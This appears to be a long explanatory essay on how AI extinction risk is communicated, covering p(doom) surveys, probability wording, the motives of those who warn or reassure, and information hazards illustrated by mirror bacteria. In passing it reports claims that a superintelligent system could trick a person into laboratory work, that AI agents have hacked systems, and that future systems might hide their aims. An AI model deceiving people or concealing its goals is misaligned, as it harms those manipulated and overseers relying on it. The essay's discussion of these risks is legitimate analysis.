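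Critics also doubt that the sample represents the field. About 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 responded, and those with strong opinions may have been more eager to take part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. This could raise or lower the estimates, since people who expect powerful machines may expect more good or more danger from them. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people had underrated the method's robustness because of misunderstandings. But even a perfectly representative sample would show only what AI researchers believe, and Grace and colleagues cautioned that experts in a subject often forecast it poorly.

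AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, the month of Coxon's resignation, but had collected the answers in December 2024. On the same general question, the median had doubled to 10 per cent while the mean had risen only to 18.3, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The doubling exaggerates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5 to 10. Across all versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 or more. A quarter said 1 per cent or less, according to the quartiles in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

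The response rate had fallen to 10 per cent. If half of the respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, the share of all those invited who would do so could be anywhere from about 5 to 95 per cent, depending on the views of the 90 per cent who didn't reply. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much even a careful summary depends on assumptions about the people who didn't reply. Portfolio also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The survey therefore can't confirm or refute what Coxon said about his former colleagues.

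The new round is more useful as evidence that serious concern predates the events of 2026 and extends beyond a few employees of two companies. It also found that, when asked about the next 30 years, more researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread (83 per cent) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46 per cent). In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also mentions, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry.

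People who want a second opinion may now ask a chatbot. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. These answers are not independent confirmation, because 18 per cent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers largely repeat what people have written. A chatbot's user could easily conclude that there is agreement on a figure, although human experts have not agreed on one.

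### The case for a number

The best argument for using numbers is that people can agree on a verbal description of a risk while meaning very different probabilities. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Christiano's "meaningful risk" is ambiguous in the same way.

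A number also lets people connect a belief to a decision. If a warning describes the chance only as "meaningful", people can't tell whether it meets their threshold for accepting the warning, whether that is 1 per cent or 20 per cent. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses a number to explain why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. That figure is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10 to 9.9 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent and mathematicians cut it by a thousandth of itself, the figure is about 830,000. Stating a number at least lets readers see the assumption, although nobody could measure a change that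 small.

Numbers also show when people disagree about the size of the risk. Hubinger says more than 10 per cent, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at less than 0.01 per cent. If both had said "the risk can't be excluded", a listener might have thought they agreed.

### The case against

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reply that precision misleads people. The two computer scientists, who first published the essay in 2024, think p(doom) mainly serves to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". People trust percentages because most of the ones they see come from a tested method. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might justify a p(doom) estimate.

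Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement to estimate the chance that a superintelligence will cause human extinction. They can't count past cases, as car insurers do with accidents, because there are none, and suggested substitutes such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligence. They also can't reason from a theory, as astronomers do with asteroids, because there is no comparable theory of how machines and governments will behave.

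Personal judgement can deserve trust if the forecaster has a good record, but a record on elections or oil prices may not carry over to extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. Waiting won't settle much either, because extinction would leave no one to compare the forecasts and survival is only weak evidence. Suppose one person gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction this decade and another 1 per cent, and we trust them equally. If the decade passes safely, our confidence in the second should rise from 50 to about 52 per cent.

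Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point is that a government can't legitimately restrict what people may build or publish without giving them reasons they can examine, and "an expert said 10 per cent" is not such a reason. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to deceive or expect safety advocates to stop giving probabilities. Shendruk is harsher and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign".

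Their argument shows that no law should depend on whether the risk is 4 or 9 per cent, but not that a hunch is worthless or that silence would be more honest. Someone who doesn't state a number still has a rough one in mind when deciding to resign, or to sign a statement that ranks the risk from AI with nuclear war. Cheap precautions are justified if the risk is not negligible, and showing that takes an argument more than a percentage. So a researcher should first explain why the danger is credible, then give the number as a summary of personal opinion. Someone who has no stable number in mind should not invent one for an interviewer.

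Researchers can also make the question easier to answer. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chance of defined catastrophes between 2025 and 2030, once with business as usual and once with practical safety measures. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual, but only five with the safety measures. A reader can see both the deadline and how much the experts think action would achieve. But examples of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large. These are not estimates of extinction, and a journalist who called them "chances of doom" would repeat an old mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked about a harsher outcome that would still leave people to check the forecast, an AI catastrophe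 that kills at least a tenth of the world's population (Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*).

### What readers make of words, ranges and doubt

Experiments support Kent's doubts about expressing probability in words. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90 per cent and "very unlikely" means one below 10 per cent. In a 2014 study across 24 countries, people took both phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the scientists intended. They interpreted the phrases more accurately when the sentence also gave the numerical range. For extinction, this suggests that "very unlikely" alone may alarm people more than the speaker wants, and that "very unlikely, less than 1 per cent" would be safer.

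The words used to describe a probability also push people toward or away from a choice. The Norwegian psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found that people were much more willing to recommend a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would help than when told this was "quite uncertain", even though they thought the two phrases meant about the same probability. A campaigner who says there is "some possibility" of extinction and a company that calls it "quite uncertain" may therefore have the same probability in mind.

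Speakers often fear that admitting doubt will make people trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. They gave people facts such as the unemployment rate, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust in the number only slightly and had little effect on trust in the source. A vague remark that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. But people know that officials measure unemployment, so the result may not hold for a guess about the chance of human extinction.

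An American survey experiment by Howe and colleagues (2019) comes closer, because it concerned predictions. People trusted climate scientists more when they gave a best and a worst case for sea level rise as well as a central estimate. The benefit disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the full effect impossible to predict. AI risk researchers are nearly always in that position, since they can't honestly offer firm limits. Gustafson and Rice found a similar pattern in their 2020 review of research on uncertainty. Error ranges seldom hurt and sometimes helped, but reports that experts disagreed often reduced belief.

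So mentioning dissent probably makes a researcher less persuasive. A researcher who leaves it out for that reason is using the audience's ignorance to persuade it, and will lose more trust when the audience finds out. In this case it would find out quickly, because LeCun often voices his dissent in public.

### How an international panel words it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, gives no p(doom). Instead, it separates what present systems can do from what future ones might. It is fairly definite that present systems can't cause humanity to lose control, as Axios notes. Experts disagree about future systems, according to the report. Some consider a loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe, up to human extinction. The report links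 this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and how people will use them.

Unlike a lone percentage, this wording gives a reader something to investigate, and it suits a document that dozens of governments have to accept. But like all verbal statements, it is vague. "Some experts" could be three people or three thousand, and "likely enough" could mean 1 per cent or 40. A writer could keep the panel's explanation of the disagreement and show roughly how many people hold each view by adding the spread of answers from the AI Impacts survey, along with its low response rate.

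### Lessons from two swine flus

Public health officials have more experience than AI researchers in warning the world about something that may not happen. Early in 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine influenza virus that seemed related to the 1918 pandemic virus. The head of the US Centers for Disease Control wrote of a "strong possibility" of a widespread epidemic. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's investigation for the government, found that experts had privately put the chance at about 2 to 20 per cent, but nobody had given politicians those estimates. By the time the warning reached the White House budget office, the health secretary was writing that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

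The government vaccinated more than 40 million people. No epidemic came, and officials stopped the programme in December after some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysing illness. Preparing a vaccine against a 2 to 20 per cent chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 was defensible. But if officials had stated that range, they could also have considered making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at the time what evidence would make his colleagues choose to store it, and got no clear answer. It is also worth asking anyone who gives a probability of extinction what evidence would make them choose a different policy.

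In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared a pandemic of a new swine flu, the top level of its alert system. The levels measured how far a virus had spread, not how dangerous it was, but many people associated the word "pandemic" with mass death. When most cases turned out to be mild, critics accused the organisation of exaggerating. A review committee chaired by Fineberg found no wrongdoing and concluded in 2011 that the organisation had also needed a clear measure of severity. The word "doom" similarly combines different outcomes, so speakers should name the one they mean before giving a probability.

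Coxon's posts also gave most readers nothing practical to do about the risk, which weakens a fear appeal. Fortune (2026) complained that he had addressed his main appeal to other researchers in the laboratories.

### Rewriting "My p(doom) is 10 per cent"

A researcher with views like Hubinger's could replace that sentence with this one:

> I think there is about a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2036, assuming that companies keep building more capable systems at today's pace and governments don't stop them. The number is my own judgement, not my employer's, and nobody knows how to calculate it. Today's systems pose little risk of this kind. I am worried about later ones that improve themselves faster than people can check them, because we have no proven way to control them. Other researchers disagree. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or something similarly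 bad, with no deadline, a quarter of those who replied said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. I would lower my number if outside testers could reliably detect a system that was hiding its aims.

The assumption about companies and governments and the test in the last sentence do not come from Hubinger's posts, and he might choose different ones. The statement takes under a minute to read aloud. If an editor has room for only one line, it could be: "AI safety researcher's personal estimate: 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 if nobody slows it down." The disagreement among researchers then belongs in the first paragraph of the story.

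## Who gains from warnings of extinction, and does that discredit them?

A speaker can state a risk clearly, with its deadline and assumptions, and still benefit from being believed. Jacob Coxon expected people to suspect his motives and wrote in his resignation posts that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Critics say that warnings of extinction advertise AI, help companies get the rules they want, and bring researchers money and status and the media an audience. There is some evidence for each charge, but none of it shows whether the danger is real.

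### Danger as advertising

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that a warning can be both alarmist and promotional. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public, and Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, writes that Anthropic's sale could value it at $2 trillion. Investors who pay such prices want the most powerful technology in history, and a machine that could end civilisation would be that powerful. Serazio thinks the warnings help sell the shares whether or not the speakers intend it.

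Serazio's own research fits this argument poorly. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and reports themes of efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Companies apparently don't expect fear to win over the public. Investors may respond to a different pitch, but he offers no evidence that they do.

Danger helps sell a product when the buyer can control it, so the charge that warnings are marketing is stronger for claims about what AI can already do. The linguist Emily Bender called such alarms part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). For example, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos could turn bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72 per cent of the time. But the test version of Firefox lacked important defences, and when Anthropic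 removed two bugs that Firefox's makers had since fixed, the rate fell to 4.4 per cent.

A warning of extinction is a worse advertisement, because it implies that nobody will be able to control the product. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* cites MIT Technology Review's view that such a warning is hardly an obvious marketing strategy. It can also drive customers away. Newport, who took the warnings of September 2026 as a threat to the public, notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus has called for a boycott of OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products.

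### Rules that suit the companies

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Suppose a licence to train powerful models costs $10 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate that the most capable systems require a licence. In October 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

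In a 2023 essay for Undark, the law professor Ryan Calo suspected a different motive. He believed most signatories of that year's extinction statement were sincere, but he pointed out that a hypothetical threat is cheaper for companies to address than bias, surveillance and lost jobs. He expected the response to extinction risk to consist of vague papers, workshops and donations. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly dismissed companies' safety promises to President Biden as "toothless".

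Sacks and Calo make different predictions. If companies use fear to obtain strict rules that only they can afford, they should support strict rules when legislators propose them. If they only want to look responsible, they should ask for regulation in general and resist particular laws. OpenAI's record fits the second prediction better:

- In 2022 it told European officials that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that Time magazine obtained.
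- In May 2023, the month of his Senate proposal, Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI law. He withdrew the threat within days.
- In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the most expensive models. The governor vetoed it.
- In 2025 Altman told the Senate that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful models.

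TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that in 2026 Altman also attended a meeting of technology ministers in North Carolina, where the US government promoted light regulation. The article quotes a Reuters judgement that the biggest AI companies want either less regulation or a role in writing it.

By contrast, Anthropic gave SB 1047 guarded support after legislators amended it, and endorsed a later California law, SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Because small companies are spared those duties, the law would do little to keep them out of the market. But SB 53 mainly requires safety plans and reports of a kind that Anthropic already published, so the company gave up little by supporting it.

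Lobbying records can show what a company wants from legislators, but not what its executives believe. An executive could sincerely fear extinction and still oppose a bill they thought was badly written. Requests for a slowdown are also hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, asked the US government in July to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. An agreed slowdown would delay their companies' new products, but it would spare them an expensive race and make it harder for others to catch up.

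### Money and status for researchers

Warnings of extinction have attracted money. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. The warnings may also help companies hire. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, calls the extinction arguments "sci-fi" and says they help laboratories recruit a certain type of person (Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*). According to The Korea Times, Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious, which gives Guerrero-Saade's claim some support.

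Funding can distort a field even when its researchers are honest. Donors who fear extinction fund people who share the fear, and a researcher who concludes that the danger is small may have to look for other work. After some years most people in the field will be worried, even if the evidence hasn't changed, so their agreement is weaker evidence of danger than it appears.

But a person who mainly wanted money would do better to build AI than to warn about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let him keep them. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, though at 75 he had less of a career to lose. Coxon quit in his first year at Anthropic, shortly before a share sale that its staff could expect to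 profit from.

People can also give up money for fame. The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, inferred from Coxon's short stay and junior position that he had joined Anthropic intending to quit, which is speculation. Private conversations are better evidence of sincerity than public posts, because the speaker gains no publicity from them. The writer Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at AI labs off the record. According to Qureshi's summary of a podcast with her, they acknowledge the risks and build AI anyway. Some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity, while others think its development is inevitable.

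Sceptics have something to sell too. Serazio mentions his latest book in his article, and Marcus's newsletter asks readers to subscribe. This is ordinary self-promotion, but anyone who discounts a warning because the speaker wrote a book about it should treat the critics the same way.

### An audience for the media

The science writer Philip Ball (2026) doesn't think the warnings are purely cynical. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, he accepts that Coxon acted in good faith and puts more of the blame on journalists. He writes that claims of doom or utopia will always get more clicks than describing AI as a useful tool that also produces a lot of rubbish. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to the recent hacking by OpenAI's agents. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked Coxon whether that was all he had.

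Research on headlines partly supports Ball. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by about 2.3 per cent, but words expressing fear slightly lowered it. The stories were not about AI, so we can't infer how a headline about extinction would do, but the result is a reason to doubt that fear always attracts clicks.

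Dismissing the danger can also attract readers, as The Daily Wire's attack on Coxon illustrates. Media outlets want an audience, which helps explain why they covered his posts so heavily, but not why he wrote them.

### What people said before they had a product

People warned about the danger of AI before there was AI to sell, which counts against the claim that companies invented the danger to sell their products. Alan Turing told a radio audience in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind and long before it had a chatbot. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

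This rules out the simplest version of the charge that these warnings are marketing, but executives may still have found an old fear useful later, or benefited from it before they had customers. OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit, which appealed to worried donors such as Elon Musk. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* cites another 2015 remark by Altman, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He may have been joking, but fear of AI and commercial ambition were evidently compatible from the start.

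Investors' reactions could provide better evidence. If warnings work as advertising, a company's value should rise after one, allowing for other news. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public share price in September 2026, so nobody could check this for Coxon's posts. Once the companies list their shares, researchers could compare prices before and after each warning. They could also compare executives' public statements with the companies' prospectuses, where a false statement can lead to a lawsuit.

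### How much a motive should count

A motive makes a warning weaker evidence, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. The odds that a danger is real, after a warning, are the odds before it multiplied by

*P*(warning if the danger is real) / *P*(warning if it isn't)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 19. A disinterested expert would warn of it with a probability of 80 per cent if it were real, and of 20 per cent, by mistake, if it weren't. The warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so the listener's odds should rise to 4 to 19, or about 17 per cent. Now suppose the speaker also profits from alarm and would warn with a probability of 60 per cent even if there were no danger. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.33, and the listener should end up at about 7 per cent. If the speaker would give the warning whether or not the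 danger were real, the listener should stay at 5 per cent.

A motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning. Listeners are wrong to dismiss the danger because people with something to sell warn of it. They are also wrong to treat 1,100 signatures as 1,100 separate pieces of evidence, since many of the signatories work together and read the same things.

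### Who gains from reassurance

Industries have more often profited from calming the public than from frightening it. In January 1954, American cigarette companies bought space in more than 400 newspapers to say they believed their products were "not injurious to health". Several people who now reassure the public about AI also stand to gain if the public believes them.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, told CBS News there was a "0 per cent" chance that AI would end humanity by 2030 and called it irresponsible to scare people, according to Forbes BiH's *Umjetna inteligencija neće nas sve ubiti*. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, so a slowdown in training would probably hurt its sales. Amjad Masad told Olson that the feared "intelligence explosion" is not as real as Anthropic thinks. He runs a company that builds its product on Anthropic's models. Yann LeCun has left Meta for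 his own company, which is developing an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors think today's approach is a dead end.

Officials have interests too. The Pentagon, which rejected the warnings that followed Coxon's resignation (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*), is also a customer of AI companies. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon that permitted "killer drones", according to NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It Is Still Intensifying* (2026). These interests don't make Huang, Masad or the Pentagon wrong. But a chip seller would probably call the danger negligible even if it weren't, so by the arithmetic above, his saying so should hardly change anyone's mind.

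Sceptics who have worked at AI companies are harder to dismiss. The BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. Some answered the warnings with "Lol" or "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fear was exaggerated because it lacked detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

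Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding a safety research company, said people in the industry joked about AI killing everyone partly because the idea was so old. His remark explains the jokes, but it isn't an argument that the danger is imaginary. He was more concerned about specific problems, such as users and hackers getting around a model's safeguards.

Samuel Marks of Anthropic has said that more senior employees tend to be more worried. The BBC's interviews don't contradict him, because interviews with a handful of people can show that laboratory staff disagree but not how many hold each view.

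### Whose expertise counts

Bender has objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In a Prospect article that quotes her, Ball complains that journalists treat people in the industry as authorities whether they promise paradise or predict doom, but ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Bender wants many kinds of expertise to count. She and Hanna have urged policymakers to rely on peer-reviewed research, including social science, over reports from companies that won't share their data.

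She is right that building a machine doesn't make someone an expert on everything it might do. Ball points out that drug developers are just as unimpressed when DeepMind's Demis Hassabis predicts that AI could eliminate all disease within about a decade. But critics can be wrong about the technology. Hanna and Bender wrote in 2024 that language models could not reason, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical research that AI systems were producing by autumn 2026.

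People who work in the AI industry are often the only witnesses to what happens inside it, so the subheading of Ball's other article goes too far in calling them less reliable commentators because they work there. In *Two dire warnings*, Marcus (2026) treats Coxon as such a witness. He thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon and says too little about present harms, but he finds Coxon's firsthand account of how people think at two leading laboratories plausible and disconcerting. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. He could observe how quickly models were improving and hear what his colleagues feared, but the work did not teach him how a virus spreads or how governments guard nuclear weapons. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* attributes to Marcus the more general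 point that most insiders who predict doom know little about the fields from which they expect it to come.

Assessing the risk of AI-made biological weapons takes more than one expert. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both biology and computer science, compares automated virus-making to Lego without instructions, since tipping the pieces onto the floor doesn't build the model (Vesti.bg's *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?*). In the same article, Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, answers that a superintelligent system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Xing is better placed to judge how hard that work is, but he can't determine from biology whether anyone will build an AI system clever enough to arrange it.

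### Five questions to ask a speaker

People can check a warning and a reassurance in the same way. The table applies five questions to Coxon and Huang.

| Question | Coxon's warning | Huang's reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Does the speaker have relevant knowledge? | Yes, of training models and of what colleagues fear, but his job did not cover biology or weapons | Yes, of chips and the AI industry, but his job does not cover biology or weapons either |
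| Are the speaker's interests public? | Yes, he named both employers | Yes, everyone knows he runs Nvidia |
| What does the claim cost the speaker? | His job | Nothing obvious |
| Is the claim specific enough to test? | Partly: he gave a deadline but no probability | Partly: he gave a number and a date, but survival to 2030 would not prove that the risk had been zero |
| Do independent judges agree? | They are divided about future systems | They don't support a figure of zero |

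Personal sacrifice is the easiest of these to overrate. It is good evidence that a speaker is sincere, but fanatics make sacrifices too, so it is poor evidence that the speaker is right. Specificity does more to help other people find mistakes. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told Vesti.bg that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. Coxon has admitted that he finds it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", so outsiders have had little to check so far.

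Independent researchers can examine extinction scenarios one at a time. Gulf News reports that researchers at RAND found that strict safeguards currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch. They also thought AI could transform the design of dangerous viruses, though they still expected people to carry out an attack. Examining scenarios this way is more useful than giving a single probability of extinction, because it identifies a decision for governments to avoid. RAND has interests too, since it depends heavily on US government contracts and has accepted grants from a foundation worried about AI, but it doesn't sell AI models.

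The companies have begun to invite outside evaluators in. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, but it gave the BBC no date. More than 100 people who work in AI have signed a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" of the companies they examine. An evaluator is more independent if the company can't choose it, dismiss it or stop it from publishing its findings.

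## What should researchers keep out of public view?

Outside evaluators are most useful when they can publish what they find, but some findings could help a reader do harm. Researchers can often publish a warning and hold back the instructions, though this is harder when the idea itself is dangerous. AI research poses a further difficulty because language models learn from published text, including text about how AI might misbehave.

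### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Three of his types matter most to people who study catastrophes:

- Data hazard: the details are dangerous, as with the genetic sequence of a lethal microbe or the blueprint of a bomb.
- Idea hazard: a capable reader needs only the general idea and can work out the rest. Even showing that something is possible helps, because a rival then knows that the effort can succeed.
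- Attention hazard: the facts are already public, but someone points out which ones matter. A person who wants to do harm has countless methods to consider, and an expert ranking of society's worst weaknesses saves them the search.

An editor can cut data from a paper and leave its argument intact, but can't do the same with an idea. "It's already on the internet" is a weak excuse for publicising dangerous information, because drawing attention to it can add to the risk. Existential-risk researchers are especially likely to create these attention hazards because their work includes comparing the ways civilisation could end. Bostrom accepted that such research might do more harm than good, though he hoped that on balance it reduced the risks.

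Hiding something can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.

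### What mirror bacteria are

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Both contain the same atoms in the same order, but you can't turn one so that it fits exactly over the other. Living things mostly use only one form of each. Their proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while most of their important sugars are right-handed. In a mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, all of these molecules would be reversed.

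Chemists already make single mirror molecules, some of them for medicines. The body's enzymes often can't break these molecules down and the immune system tends to ignore them, so a mirror drug could work for longer. The same properties would be alarming in a whole bacterium, which might infect people, animals and plants without setting off many of their immune defences, because those defences recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

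A mirror bacterium would also have disadvantages. Many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it, and British government advisers have noted that its reversed structure might make it worse at infecting cells. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria think a robust enough strain could spread anyway. Biologists can test how immune cells respond to single mirror molecules, but they could observe a complete mirror bacterium only by building one.

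### From a private worry to a public warning

Several of those scientists had once hoped to create mirror organisms, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, they first examined the danger among themselves, with specialists in immunology, ecology and biosecurity, and their analysis changed their minds.

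They could then have warned only the few laboratories and funders involved, in confidence, which would have drawn less attention from anyone looking for a weapon. But mirror life was already a known ambition in synthetic biology, so silence could not have hidden the idea. A hostile reader also could not have acted on the paper soon. Two of the authors, writing for Think Global Health, estimated that the technology was 10 to 30 years away. James Smith, another author, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, and gave this as a reason to discuss the danger now. Funders, however, could act on the paper immediately by refusing grants. A private agreement would also have left out any laboratory that took up the work later without knowing why others had stopped.

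In December 2024, *Science* published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a three-page article by 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates. The article argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe, but it did not oppose work on single mirror molecules. It was released with a 299-page technical report on how feasible mirror bacteria are and what harm they might do.

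Adamala and colleagues released the full evidence along with their warning, which Sagan and his colleagues had not done with nuclear winter. Their feasibility report came close to full publication, since a would-be builder could also learn from it which obstacles remain. But without the report, other biologists would have had to take the danger on trust.

### What has happened since

Scientists have held follow-up meetings in several countries to examine the report's findings. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) comments on a workshop about biosafety and biosecurity. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) reports John Glass as saying that nearly everyone agrees creating mirror life would be "a very, very bad idea". Glass is not the most neutral judge of that agreement, because he is one of the 38 authors of the warning.

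Official bodies took up the subject in 2026. The fullest list comes from a second-hand account in Russian, KZ24 News' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026):

- The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned that mirror cells could, in some scenarios, spread among people or in the environment, with potentially catastrophic results.
- The World Health Organization judged the technology to be at least about a decade away.
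- In July, RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone anywhere from creating mirror life.
- On 28 September, specialists in synthetic biology, biosafety and regulation met at the National University of Singapore.

None of these steps is a binding ban. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, describes scientists who are still campaigning for one, or at least for heavy restrictions. One difficulty is deciding which research to restrict, because some work on useful mirror molecules could also make a mirror cell easier to build. The Straits Times article proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and limiting work aimed at mirror life, but not work on the useful molecules.

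The disclosure about mirror bacteria has gone well so far. Prominent scientists have publicly given up the goal of making them, and official advisers have taken the warning seriously. Nobody expected a mirror bacterium to exist by 2026, so the fact that none does is not evidence that the disclosure worked.

### Choosing how much to say

Mirror life was an unusually good case for publication, and other discoveries may call for more caution. Complete silence makes the most sense when other people are unlikely to make the same discovery and nobody could build a defence. If others are likely to make it, silence gains a little time but leaves defenders unprepared.

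A dangerous finding also stays secret only if everyone who knows about it stays quiet. Suppose five teams separately find something that nobody should publish, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas called this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic team decides for everyone. A researcher who wants to publish should therefore consult others who know about the finding and take their reluctance seriously.

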